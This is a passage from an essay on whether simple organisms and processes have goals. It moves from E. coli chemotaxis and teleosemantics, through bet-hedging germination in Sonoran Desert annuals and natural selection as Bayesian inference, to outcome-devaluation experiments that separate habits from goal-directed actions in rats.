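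*E. coli* has a memory. Methylation is slow, so the cell's tumbling reflects where it has recently been. Mayo and Soto (2025), in *Bacterial chemotaxis considering memory effects*, calculate that this can smooth the response over as much as 170 micrometres. But the pathway contains no estimates of what would happen if the cell kept going or if it turned. If a mutation reversed the effect of CheY-P on the flagella, the cell would keep swimming away from food for as long as it lived, because it has no expectation about the results of tumbling that experience could contradict.

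### Functions and signals

Such a mutant would be malfunctioning, because its swimming machinery would fail to perform the function it was selected for. Cells whose receptors lengthened their runs towards nutrients presumably divided more often than cells that swam at random, so the machinery's function is to lead the cell to food. Mattingly and colleagues cite evidence that chemotaxis still gives cells this advantage where chemicals are unevenly spread.

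In the theory known as teleosemantics, the philosopher Ruth Millikan uses selected functions to explain what signals are about. As Mann and Pain set it out, a sender produces a signal on which a receiver conditions its behaviour, and the two must cooperate, meaning that they share a function. The signal's descriptive content is whatever must be true of the world for the receiver's response to perform its function. Its directive content is the effect the receiver should bring about. In *E. coli*, the receptors and CheA are the sender, CheY-P is the signal, and the motors that drive the flagella are the receivers. Turning helps when food is getting scarcer along the present course, so a rise in CheY-P means roughly "it is getting worse this way" and also "turn".

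A signal's descriptive content can differ from its cause, so a signal can be false. If a drop in some useless chemical raises CheY-P while food is increasing, the signal is false, even though every molecule has behaved as usual.

The directive content resembles a represented goal in that it concerns a turn that has not happened yet, but the signal does not carry it separately from the description. A person's beliefs and desires are separate. She can believe that the shop is open without wanting milk, or want milk while believing that the shop is shut, and her actions depend on how the two combine. No molecule in this pathway represents a place with more food separately from the fact that food is getting scarcer, so the cell has nothing it could combine with different information to reach the same place by another method. Teleosemantics gives the bacterium signals that can be right or wrong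 about the present, which is much more than the thermostat's coil has on its own, but it does not give the bacterium a represented goal.

### Is persisting the same as being selected?

Selection in bacteria works through copying. A cell divides, its daughters inherit its genes, and better swimmers leave more daughters. Mann and Pain try to obtain functions for a much wider class of systems, using earlier moments in a single system's life in place of ancestors. Simplified a little, Millikan's definition gives an item a proper function if three conditions hold:

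1. Some of the item's ancestors had a certain effect.
2. Among those ancestors and other things without the trait, the trait went together with the effect, in part because it caused it.
3. This connection helps to explain why the item exists now.

A system in its attractor keeps returning to the same states, and Mann and Pain count each return as a "reproduction" of the previous visit. The boundary's earlier actions on its surroundings help to explain why the system is still in its attractor, while other things, such as a drop of ink, have dispersed. In the version they discuss, the free energy principle holds for any system with a Markov blanket that settles into an attractor, so they conclude that all such systems have proper functions.

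The weak point is "reproduction". Millikan requires not only that the copy be like the original, but that it would have been different if the original had been different in some respect. Genes meet this requirement, since a mutation in the mother turns up in her daughters. An attractor tends to erase such differences. Suppose a cell's energy reserve was 50 this morning and is 50 now. If it had been 45 this morning, the cell's regulation would have made up the shortfall and the reserve would still be 50. The present value hardly depends on the earlier one. Mann and Pain hold that if one state in a class of equivalent states had been different, the rest of the class would have been different as well, but that follows from how they define the class and does not show that the earlier state made the later one like itself.

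They accept a reviewer's complaint that their reading stretches Millikan's account almost too far, and they offer a weaker conclusion in case it does go too far. If there is a workable notion of function for things that merely persist, then the systems Friston describes have functions of that kind. Whether there is such a notion depends on how much differential persistence resembles selection.

Natural selection resembles the sorting of pebbles on a beach up to a point. If a beach starts with 500,000 hard pebbles and 500,000 soft ones, and waves destroy 1% of the remaining soft pebbles each year and none of the hard ones, then after 700 years about 440 soft pebbles remain and nearly every pebble is hard. Hardness explains why the hard pebbles are still there. But none of them is harder than the hardest pebble at the start, and the beach has fewer pebbles than before. When bacteria die, others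 divide and replace them, and a daughter cell can carry a slight improvement on anything that came before, which later generations can improve further. Sorting alone could not have assembled receptors, CheA, CheY and motors into a working system.

Basing functions on persistence also gives them to too many things. A candle flame's heat melted wax a minute ago, which helps explain why the flame is still burning while others have gone out, so melting wax counts as the flame's proper function. Someone might accept that, but a bacterium born with a faulty receptor is a harder case. On Millikan's original account, the receptor has the function of detecting aspartate and fails to perform it, because receptors in the cell's ancestors did detect aspartate and spread as a result. If the cell's only ancestors are its own earlier moments, its receptor has never detected anything, so it has no function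 to fail to perform. Selected functions were interesting because they set a standard that an individual can fall short of from birth, and functions based on persistence don't set that standard.

### A duplicate with no history

If ends come from history, something without a history should have no ends. Philosophers illustrate this with Swampman, an exact molecular duplicate of a living person that forms by coincidence when lightning strikes a swamp. Teleosemantics implies that Swampman's heart has no function and that his thoughts are about nothing, although he walks and talks like the original.

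The same could happen to a bacterium. A duplicate *E. coli* would swim up a gradient of aspartate just as well as the cell beside it. If the ordinary cell swims in order to reach food and the duplicate does not, that difference has no effect on what either cell will do. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a goal should help explain what a creature does next. The objection has less force against a claim about functions alone, because explaining where a mechanism came from is different from explaining its next movement.

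Mann and Pain reply that the free energy principle does not apply to Swampman at first either, because the probabilities that define free energy come from a system's past, and he has none. As he moves about and survives, he builds up a record of sensory states and slowly acquires both a free energy and proper functions. They quote the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who similarly thinks that a swamp creature would rapidly acquire functions once it began to learn from the results of its actions.

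The reply shows that the two theories can treat the case alike, but it is less compelling as a defence of history. The tea's long-run distribution followed from its present conditions, regardless of where the tea had been. Swampman's could likewise follow from his present make-up and surroundings, in which case he would have a surprise and a free energy from the first second. Mann and Pain also put little weight on intuitions about such remote possibilities, which is reasonable. Anyone who bases an organism's ends on self-maintenance can say that Swampman has ends from the start, since he will fall apart unless he feeds.

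### The chemical, the food or the offspring

Experiments can separate what the cell's machinery responds to from what it is for. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* lists the findings of Julius Adler's experiments, published in 1969, on what attracts *E. coli*. The bacteria swam towards some chemicals they could not metabolise, and failed to swim towards others they metabolised extensively. An attractant still attracted them when another chemical they could metabolise was present. Some mutants had lost their attraction to a chemical but could still consume it. The swimming seemed to depend on whether a chemical excited the receptors, not on whether it benefited the cell.

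A cell that has reached the peak concentration of such a useless attractant has succeeded if its end was the chemical, but failed if its end was food or reproduction, because it cannot grow on what it has found.

Evolutionary history suggests that the bacterium's end is food rather than the chemical it follows. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* reports that, even among chemicals of the same class, the strongest attractants tend to be the ones bacteria prefer to consume. Bacteria that gained the ability to break down pollutants apparently also evolved attraction to them. We would expect both findings if receptors spread because they led bacteria to food. However, *Structural basis for ligand recognition by a Cache chemosensory domain* found only a partial correlation between attraction and use as food in *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that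 infects plants. It also notes that some attractants without food value are signals from the environment or from a host. A cell that follows one of these may still be doing what its receptor is for, since the signal can lead it to something useful.

It is harder to say whether the receptor's end is food or offspring, because selection works through the whole chain. Binding leads to longer runs, which lead to food, then division, then more cells with the same receptors. One can say that every trait contributes to reproduction and that this one does so by finding food, which is a sensible way to describe organs. Mann and Pain note a similar but larger disagreement. For Millikan, a living system's ultimate function is to reproduce, and minimising free energy is a means to that, while for Friston, reproduction is a means to minimising free energy. No measurement of the bacterium could settle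 which is the end and which is the means.

This matters for whether the bacterium itself has a goal. Two lineages could have identical receptors for the same chemical, though one ate it and the other followed it to a host. Natural selection would have fixed a different end in each lineage, yet a cell from either would behave the same way in any test. A person who wants food and finds the tin empty will look elsewhere. But if Adler's picture is complete, going unfed does not make a bacterium leave the peak of an attractant it cannot feed on, because its nutritional state does not affect its flagella. It is more accurate to say that the bacterium has a mechanism that served an end in its ancestors than to say that it is pursuing food.

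Adler's picture is probably not complete. *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, which compares the two kinds of mechanism in a computer model, cites growing evidence that metabolism continually influences swimming in various bacteria, and some evidence that it may do so alongside the mechanisms Adler studied. In some cases the cells appear to respond to changes in the electron transport system, the series of reactions that supplies much of their energy. Such a cell could leave a useless attractant because it was getting no energy from it. Its behaviour would depend on something much closer to the benefit for which that behaviour evolved, so "food" would better describe what the cell was after. The cell still would not need to represent a meal it had not yet had.

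### Preparing for what usually comes next

Chemotaxis works over a few seconds, but microbes also prepare for conditions that arrive later. When *E. coli* enters a mammal, it warms up immediately, then runs short of oxygen once it reaches the gut. In 2008 Tagkopoulos and his co-authors found that warming and loss of oxygen changed the activity of the bacterium's genes in strikingly similar ways, as if warmth were a sign that oxygen would soon run out. They then grew bacteria in an artificial environment where warmth and low oxygen no longer went together. Over generations, the two responses became less similar.

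In 2009, Mitchell and colleagues studied a case in which the order of events is clearer. As *E. coli* passes along the gut, it encounters the sugar lactose before the sugar maltose. Lactose switched on genes for using both sugars, but maltose did not switch on the genes for using lactose. If lactose had this effect merely because the two sugars are similar, maltose should have switched on the lactose genes too. Bacteria that lived for many generations with lactose and without maltose lost the early activation of the maltose genes. Mitchell and colleagues found a comparable one-way preparation in yeast.

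The response would spread in some places and disappear in others, depending on how often maltose follows lactose. Suppose that making the maltose enzymes early reduces a cell's growth by 1 unit but prevents a loss of 5 units if maltose arrives. If maltose follows lactose with probability p, the average gain is 5p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.2. The average gain is 3.5 units in a gut where p is 0.9, but a cell in a flask with no maltose loses 1 unit.

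The bacterium predicts in the sense that its present state matches conditions that are likely but have not yet begun, though it does not plan. A cell in the flask wastes resources preparing every time it meets lactose, and never revises its "expectation". Selection acted on the difference between cells in the population that prepared and cells that did not, so no single cell had to represent both options. Some theorists describe this kind of selection as Bayesian updating. Tagkopoulos and his co-authors compared their result to associative learning, but in that comparison the lineage learns, not the individual cell.

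### Homeostasis, allostasis and counterfactuals

Corcoran and colleagues place such abilities between simple feedback and thought. They describe three imaginary creatures, each loosely based on *E. coli*.

Corcoran and colleagues describe a simplified bacterium that has only homeostasis, which means it corrects disturbances after they happen. It "expects" plenty of nutrient and keeps swimming while the mismatch between expectation and input shrinks. When the mismatch grows, it tumbles. They say that it lives in "a perpetual present" and cannot learn from earlier journeys. They acknowledge that a real bacterium combines information over several seconds, which makes it less likely to tumble at a chance dip in the readings.

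Another creature has an internal clock and is capable of allostasis, or regulation in advance. Its surroundings become colder and thicker at night, so swimming takes more energy. It has no sensor for temperature, but its energy use rises at the same phase of every cycle whatever it does, and it comes to save its most demanding activities for the warmer hours. It slows down in the evening before the cold arrives, and speeds up at its usual time even on an unusually cold morning. This is part of the advantage, since an animal that adjusted to every fluctuation would lose the benefit of knowing the pattern. The clock becomes a disadvantage when the pattern itself shifts, as it does for travellers who cross several time zones.

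The last creature can consider what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose sunlight dries up patches of nutrient. Before it tumbles, the creature simulates the result in a sunny world and in a shady one, and judges which world is more like its own. In the shade it may tolerate a falling concentration and tumble only when nutrient is critically low. It can also act just to find out which world it is in. To choose, it has to calculate the expected free energy of each option. Corcoran and colleagues use "temporal depth" only for this ability to compare the results of possible actions. The creature with the clock has what they call parametric depth, a model with fast and slow levels. It can adapt to the future but doesn't choose among possible futures.

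They propose that only the last creature counts as cognitive. They think all living bacteria may belong with the creature that has a clock, citing the studies by Tagkopoulos and Mitchell among their reasons. They would accept *E. coli* as a cognitive agent if experiments showed that it sought out information in order to plan its next search for food, but not if simpler mechanisms accounted for the behaviour.

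Their boundary is less sharp in one of their own examples. They describe it as allostasis when an animal detects a predator and raises its heart rate and releases energy before anything has harmed it. They explain that the body tolerates this upheaval because it is expected to avoid a much worse outcome, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this appeals to expected free energy. By their later definition, an animal that worked this out for itself would be cognitive. The example can still count as allostasis if the animal inherited the response through natural selection because it benefited its ancestors. They say something similar about a horse that grows its winter coat as the days shorten, without any strategy of its own. An observer who saw only the racing heart or the thickening coat could not tell an inherited response from a calculated one. To separate them, an experimenter would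 have to change what usually follows the cue and see whether the individual changes its response, or only its descendants do.

The proposal is also about cognition and doesn't settle which systems have preferences. Corcoran and colleagues follow Friston in treating the states an organism expects to occupy as the ones it values, and they apply this to their simplest creature as well as to the one that plans. On their account, a bacterium without temporal depth therefore values some states even though it doesn't think. It is doubtful that valuing a state in this sense amounts to preferring it, because a state can be usual without being favoured, as chronic pain is. Natural selection explains an organism's ends better than frequency does. Most tadpoles of a species are eaten by predators, but their bodies are built for escaping because they descend from the few that escaped.

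## Desert seeds: preparing for a future that nothing foresees

*E. coli* can prepare for maltose because lactose usually comes first. Annual plants in the Sonoran Desert have a less reliable cue. Their seeds sprout after rain in the cooler months, but the seedlings reproduce only if more rain follows, and in some years most of them die. A plant whose seeds had all sprouted before such a drought would leave no descendants. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* explains that a fraction of desert annuals' seeds do not germinate even when conditions are favourable. This is much like a farmer keeping some grain in the barn, except that the farmer does it because she can imagine the crop failing.

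### The best fraction to germinate

In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), the biologist Dan Cohen worked out what fraction of the seeds should germinate each year. In the simplest form of his model, each year is good with probability p and bad otherwise. A seed that germinates yields Y seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and every dormant seed survives. If a fraction G germinates, a good year multiplies the number of seeds by (1 − G) + GY, which is 1 + G(Y − 1), and a bad year multiplies it by 1 − G.

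Growth over many years is the product of these factors, so its logarithm is a sum. The average amount added each year is

r(G) = p log[1 + G(Y − 1)] + (1 − p) log(1 − G)

Long-run growth is highest where the slope of r is zero:

p(Y − 1)/[1 + G(Y − 1)] = (1 − p)/(1 − G)

Solving for G gives

G = p − (1 − p)/(Y − 1)

If half of all years are good and Y is 11, the best fraction is 0.5 − 0.5/10 = 0.45. A good year then multiplies the seeds by 5.5 and a bad year by 0.55. Together, a good year and a bad year roughly triple the seeds, equivalent to growth of 74% a year.

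A plant that maximised the expected number of seeds next year would germinate all of them, because a germinated seed yields 5.5 seeds on average and a dormant one remains one seed. But the first bad year would end the line, and the chance of ten years without one is 1 in 1,024. The expected number of seeds after ten years is still about 25 million for each original seed, because on average one line in 1,024 has grown 26-billion-fold and the rest are extinct. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its chance of extinction approaches certainty.

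Hedging therefore lowers the arithmetic mean of the yearly factors but raises their geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would give the same long-run growth. With these numbers, germinating 45% of the seeds instead of all of them cuts the arithmetic mean from 5.5 to about 3 and raises the geometric mean from 0 to 1.74. Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, count delayed germination as bet hedging if it reduces both the arithmetic mean and the variation between years, and as adaptive if it also raises the geometric mean.

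The result depends on all the plants having the same weather. If drought killed seedlings independently, each with a chance of one half, about half would succeed every year, and a large population that germinated all its seeds would grow 5.5-fold annually. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) distinguishes between risks that vary from individual to individual, for which the arithmetic mean matters, and risks that affect the whole population at once. The assumption that every dormant seed survives matters less. If half of them died each year, the best fraction to germinate would rise only to about 0.48.

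### What the plants do

Clauss and Venable tested the prediction on *Plantago insularis*, or desert Indian wheat. They searched old rainfall records for winters with a month of more than 17 mm of rain, which they took to be enough for germination. They counted such a winter as good if more than 24 mm fell the next month and more than 30 mm the month after. Of these winters, 78% were good at Florence, Arizona, but only 11% at Sentinel, Arizona. If a successful plant leaves 100 seeds, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is 0.78 at Florence and 0.10 at Sentinel.

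Over four years in the field, germination averaged about 68% at Florence and 29% at Sentinel. The difference is in the predicted direction, but Sentinel's average combines very different winters. Two had less than 10 mm of rain, and almost nothing sprouted. In the other two, 18% and 97% of the seeds germinated. When Clauss and Venable tested seeds from several sites under the same range of conditions, seeds from drier sites had less strict requirements for germination. The low average at a dry site therefore arises partly because the ground is seldom wet enough, and does not mean that its seeds are especially unlikely to germinate under given conditions.

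*Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals* (Venable, 2007) provides stronger evidence, from 22 years of records on ten species. It measured how the plants fared, whereas Clauss and Venable had to infer this from rainfall. Species whose reproductive success varied more from year to year had lower average germination fractions, and their success also tended to depend more on rain in the growing season. Venable calls this a definitive test, but ten species is a small sample, and the species may differ in other relevant ways.

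Plants can also respond to signs of what the coming season will be like. Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* extends the model to organisms with some information about the season ahead, and finds the best fraction of seeds to germinate for each signal. Suppose heavy early rain means an 80% chance of a good year, light early rain means a 20% chance, and the two are equally common. The plants should germinate 78% of their seeds after heavy rain and 12% after light rain. Using the signal raises their long-run growth from 74% to 111% a year. Gremer, Kimball and Venable's *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* calls this predictive germination and notes that plants can combine it with bet hedging. Predictive germination resembles the bacterium's early response to lactose. Bet hedging covers the uncertainty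 that remains after the plant has responded to the signs.

### A fraction without a forecaster

Suppose four lines of plants inherit different germination fractions. Each line starts with 1,000 seeds and goes through the same six winters, with Y again equal to 11.

| Fraction germinating | Start | Good | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 7,200 | 6,480 | 5,832 |
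| 45% | 1,000 | 5,500 | 30,250 | 16,638 | 91,506 | 50,328 | 27,681 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 11,000 | 121,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two good winters, the line that germinates all its seeds has four times as many seeds as the line that germinates 45%, but the next winter wipes it out. By the end, the 45% line has more seeds than the other three together. No plant compares the four fractions or has any information about how often good winters come. The result requires only that offspring resemble their parents and that the weather affect the lines differently.

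No seed has to contain the number 0.45, either. Seed coats might vary in thickness by chance, for example, so that only the seeds with thinner coats sprout in a given winter. A gene that made coats slightly thicker on average would then lower the fraction that sprouts, and selection could adjust that fraction by favouring or removing such genes.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

The replicator equation describes how the shares of the four lines change. If fᵢ is the share of type i in the population, wᵢ is its fitness (here, the factor by which it multiplies) and w̄ is the average fitness, its share in the next generation is

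fᵢ′ = fᵢwᵢ / w̄

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis hᵢ after some evidence e, has the same form:

P(hᵢ|e) = P(hᵢ)P(e|hᵢ) / P(e)

*Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry, 2019) matches selection with Bayesian inference term by term. A type's share of the population corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, its fitness to the likelihood, and its share after selection to the posterior. Average fitness corresponds to P(e), the overall probability of the evidence.

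If two types each make up half of a population and have fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8, the average fitness is 1, so their new shares are 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A statistician who gives two hypotheses even odds, and then makes an observation with probability 0.6 under one and 0.4 under the other, also ends up giving the hypotheses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A fitness of 1.2 cannot be a probability, but the results match because only the ratio between the fitnesses affects the shares. If the fitnesses stay the same and the statistician makes the same observation again, both calculations give 0.69 and 0.31.

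Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, takes the match literally and concludes that inference does not need a human mind. He describes a device that Francis Galton built for a lecture on heredity in 1877. Beads in a top compartment represent the traits of the parents. They fall into a middle compartment, where a curved partition removes some according to fitness, and the survivors form the next generation at the bottom. Statisticians have since used the device to illustrate Bayes' theorem.

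The biologist Steven Frank, whose mathematics Campbell relies on, is less enthusiastic. In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), he acknowledges the formal match but says the analogy has "never developed into a coherent framework" that helps much in understanding selection. Campbell answers that Frank's own paper develops one. Frank has a point about the general case, since any process that multiplies shares by positive numbers and rescales them will look like Bayes' rule. The "hypothesis" may mean only "this type does well here".

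For the desert plants, however, the hypotheses have real content. Define a number q for each line:

q = [1 + G(Y − 1)]/Y

A line's fitness is then Yq in a good year and (1 − q)Y/(Y − 1) in a bad one. The factors Y and Y/(Y − 1) are the same for every line, so they cancel when we compare shares. That leaves q in a good year and 1 − q in a bad one, which are the probabilities of those outcomes if a year is good with probability q. The four lines in the table correspond to the hypotheses that this probability is 0.18, 0.5, 0.91 and 1. Selection among the lines over the six winters gives the same result as a statistician weighing those four hypotheses against the same data. The line that germinates every seed corresponds to q = 1, the hypothesis that every year is good, which a single bad winter refutes. In the long run, the line whose q is closest to the true frequency of good years tends to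 win.

The statistician can also use her conclusion to forecast next winter or decide how much grain to sow. The population's "posterior" is only the share of seeds that belong to each line, and no plant uses it to forecast or decide anything.

*Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* extends the comparison by matching mutation to "prediction", the step in which someone tracking a changing quantity updates her estimate before the next observation. But mutation only spreads the population over more possibilities, most of them no better suited to the coming winter. It doesn't look ahead the way a person tracking a ship can when she shifts her estimate in the direction the ship is heading.

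### Does selection have goals?

Friston accepts the Bayesian description of selection and treats an organism's fitness as the evidence for the hypothesis that organisms of its kind can survive where they live. But he distinguishes evolution from agents that act with a purpose. He argues that natural selection minimises surprise but not *expected* surprise, which would require taking account of the fitness expected under alternative ways of evolving. The alternatives in natural selection are living rivals, not simulated futures like a planner's. He is arguing directly against the idea that evolution is conscious, but he makes the same distinction for purposeful action.

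He illustrates the difference with viruses and vegans. A population of viruses can adapt to its host's defences because the viruses that evade them leave more copies. A vegan can refuse a meal because of the consequences she thinks buying it would have, even if neither she nor any of her ancestors has seen those consequences happen.

The desert plants complicate the part about expected surprise. With good and bad years equally likely, the average surprise of a year is 0.69 under the 45% line's estimate and 1.25 under the 90% line's. The difference of about 0.55 equals the difference between their long-run growth rates, r(G). So the line with the lowest average surprise wins, when good and bad years are weighted by how often they occur. A planner who knew those frequencies could calculate the same average in advance, as an expected surprise. Selection favours the same line because of winters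 that have already happened, so it matches the planner's choice only as long as future winters are like past ones.

The evolution of evolvability, a population's capacity to adapt, is a harder case for Friston. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment that Barnett and colleagues published in 2025. They repeatedly forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short repeated sequence in a regulatory gene that made mutations there very likely. The repeat worked like a switch, so the lineage could adapt quickly each time the experimenters changed the conditions.

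In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found two such routes in self-replicating computer programs. In one, the effects of mutations changed in a way that helped the programs readapt to earlier environments. In the other, mutation rates rose, which helped the programs adapt to new environments.

Selection appears to have prepared these lineages for changes still to come. *Natural Selection Promotes Antigenic Evolvability* reports that many biologists have resisted the idea that selection promotes evolvability, both because it seems to imply such preparation and because evolvability belongs to populations, on which selection acts only weakly. It argues that these objections are weaker for many disease-causing microbes. The microbes inside one host are often nearly identical genetically, so what helps the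 group usually helps its members.

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) suggests how evolution could appear to have foresight. Selection may pick up regularities shared by past environments, as well as the particular traits those environments favoured. New traits that fit those regularities may then be useful in an environment the lineage has never encountered. *Evolutionary Connectionism* cites work on pairs of traits that shows how this can happen. If selection repeatedly favours longer forelegs and longer hind legs together, development tends to evolve so that one mutation lengthens both. The next time longer legs are useful, the population can evolve them faster.

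When lineages differ in how they mutate, selection among them compares alternative ways of evolving. This is close to what Friston says selection cannot do, although he mentions "selection for selectability" earlier in the same essay. But these lineages have all existed, and they differ in success because of changes that have already happened. If Barnett and colleagues had stopped switching the conditions, a gene that mutated so easily would probably have become a liability, and the lineage could not have adjusted for that in advance. Friston's argument is therefore stronger when it rests on whether the alternatives are living rivals or lie inside one system than when it rests on whether the process minimises expected surprise.

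Selection is end-directed in at least the weak sense. A population that starts by germinating 10% or 90% of its seeds will tend towards 45% if suitable variants arise. The end point changes with the climate, just as the tea's final temperature changes with the room's. No result would count as a failure of selection, either. When a line goes extinct, its seeds have failed to reproduce, but selection has not malfunctioned, and selection was not itself selected over rival processes for some effect it had. To that extent, the proposal that groups evolution with the cooling tea seems right.

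### Does the seed inherit a goal?

Dormancy has a selected function, because plant lines that kept some seeds in the ground outlasted those that didn't. This doesn't by itself show that each seed inherits the goal of getting its line through bad years.

Suppose a plant drops 100 genetically identical seeds on the same patch of soil, and 45 of them sprout after the rain. If each seed aimed to leave as many seeds as possible next year, all 100 should have sprouted, since sprouting yields 5.5 seeds on average and waiting leaves one. If each aimed to survive until next year as a seed, none should have sprouted. The split makes sense for the lineage over many winters, but a single seed can only sprout or stay dormant. A seed that stays dormant in a good year isn't malfunctioning, even though the seed next to it may leave eleven descendants.

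The line of plants has no representation of survival, though it might be a better candidate for having the goal. In a place where every year was good, it would keep germinating only 45% of its seeds until selection replaced it. The plants inherit a way of responding to rain that suited the winters their ancestors went through.

That response carries some information about the climate but, like the signal inside *E. coli*, it does not separate facts from aims. A fraction of 45% is best if half of all years are good and a successful plant leaves 11 seeds, but also if 54% of years are good and a successful plant leaves six. Someone who knew only the fraction could not tell which situation had produced it.

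### Selection and planning

A farmer might face the same odds as the plants. In half of all years she harvests eleven times the grain she sowed, in the other half she harvests nothing, and stored grain keeps perfectly. If she also sows 45% of her grain each year, an observer who counted only seeds could not tell her policy from the plants'.

The farmer can reach that policy by imagining what a drought would do if she sowed everything, and so reject that option without losing any seed. Among the plants, a line that germinates all its seeds has to exist before selection can act against it, and a run of good winters may first make it the most common in the desert. The farmer can also think of something new, such as digging a well, whereas selection cannot favour an alternative that has not yet appeared in any plant.

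Looking further ahead would not by itself make her hedge. If she wants only to maximise the expected amount of grain, she should sow everything whether she looks one year ahead or ten. Over ten years, each original grain yields an expected 25 million grains if she sows everything and about 64,000 if she sows 45% each year. She could predict every consequence correctly, sow everything, and almost certainly be ruined. To choose 45%, she must care more about long-run growth, or about avoiding ruin, than about the expected total. Temporal depth lets her compare the outcomes, but it does not determine which she should prefer.

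The farmer's information is in her memory and records, and she can use it for other purposes, such as using her estimate of the chance of drought to decide whether to borrow money. The plants' information is in their genes and in the proportions of the different lines, and it affects little besides germination. The fraction that germinates also depends partly on things outside the plants, as the readily sprouting seeds from dry sites show. The soil also contains seeds from earlier years, so part of each new generation comes from parents that lived before the latest round of selection.

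These differences matter most when the climate changes. Suppose good years fall from one in two to one in five, so that the best fraction to germinate drops from 45% to 12%. A line that keeps germinating 45% shrinks by about 13% a year in the long run, while a line that germinates 12% grows by nearly 6%. If the farmer believes a forecast of the change, she can sow less before the first dry year arrives. If she only notices that harvests have failed more often, she can adjust within a few seasons.

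Selection can't act on the new winters until they happen. If one seed in a thousand already belongs to a 12% line, that line will typically take about 36 years to become as common as the old one. By then the old line will have fallen to less than 1% of its original numbers. If no such seeds exist, the population will keep shrinking unless a suitable mutation appears.

Changing strategy faster would not always save the plants. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) summarises a study by Cuello and colleagues, who used 30 years of data to model ten Sonoran Desert species under predicted rainfall. In the model, each species could switch instantly, rather than through selection, to the germination strategy that best suited the new climate. All ten still became less abundant than under the historical rainfall, and the new strategies gave some species only a small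 advantage. The fall in average rainfall did more harm than the greater unpredictability, and hedging offers little protection against a lasting shortage. A farmer whose land dried out in this way could plant a different crop or leave.

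## A rat pressing a lever: habit and goal told apart

The desert plants inherit their response to rain, and only selection can change it, whereas a rat can acquire a new response within days. If pressing a lever brings food, a hungry rat soon presses it often. Edward Thorndike argued in 1911 that rewards strengthen a connection between a situation and a movement. On his account, the sight of the lever triggers the press. Edward Tolman argued in the 1930s that animals expect results from what they do. On his account, the rat presses because it has learned that pressing produces food and it wants some. Both accounts predict that a hungry rat will press. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, recounts that psychologists made little progress on this question for decades because they had no experiment that could decide it.

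### Making the food unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson published an experiment in 1981 that could separate the two accounts. The method, outcome devaluation, reduces what the food is worth to the rat without giving the rat any further experience of the lever. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the procedure. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other type free, whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then took the lever away, let each rat eat one of the two types, and made it feel sick afterwards, until it refused to eat that type. Some rats came to dislike the pellets they had worked for, and others the free ones. Finally, the experimenters put the lever back and counted presses without delivering any pellets.

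The rats that disliked the pellets they had earned pressed less than the rats that disliked the free ones. The groups differed only in whether pressing had produced the pellet they now disliked. General nausea cannot explain the result, because both groups had been sick, and a dislike of the box cannot explain it either, because all the rats had eaten both types of pellet during training. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked, so the rats must have learned on separate occasions that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is disgusting, and then combined the two.

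The test has to take place without food, because otherwise a rat could press, taste the pellet and learn from the result. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed about as often as other rats while no pellets arrived, but less often once pressing brought pellets again. The later drop shows that they did dislike the pellets, even though this hadn't affected their pressing during the test without food.

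### Belief and desire

For Dickinson, an action is goal-directed if it depends on a belief that the action causes an outcome and on a present desire for that outcome. Experimenters can test for the desire by devaluing the outcome, and for the belief by changing what the action achieves. In a 1998 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson, each lever press had a 5% chance of producing food. The experimenters then added free food, with a 5% chance of delivery in every second without a press. Pressing no longer gained the rats anything if the free food was the same kind as the earned food, but if it was a different kind, they could still get more of the earned kind by pressing. The rats pressed more when the foods were different, as they should if they knew what pressing produced.

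Other behaviour that looks directed at food fails this sort of test. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and that pecked at the signal. The experimenters then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. After a while the signal no longer meant food, and the pigeon stopped pecking. The food then came back, the signal meant food again, and the pigeon resumed pecking and lost the food. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. The food it got by not pecking restarted the pecking each time, although anyone who had seen the pigeon only before the change would have said it was pecking to get food.

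The tests can also fail to detect a goal that a rat has. Heyes and Dickinson report that when rats are thirsty instead of hungry, they change how much they work for a sugar solution only if they have previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Apparently, a rat has to learn how much it values a drink when thirsty. An experimenter who omitted this step would see no change in the rat's behaviour and might wrongly conclude that it had no goal.

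### Stored values and a model of consequences

Computer scientists who study reinforcement learning (learning from reward) distinguish two mechanisms that match the two explanations of the rat's pressing. A "model-free" system stores a value for each action in each state, based on the rewards that followed it. Friston and colleagues describe this store as a lookup table, with a row for each state and a column for each action. The system finds the row for its present state and takes the action with the highest value. Unlike the lookup table, a "model-based" system has temporal depth. It learns what each action leads to and how much each result is worth, and works out the value of its options when it has to choose.

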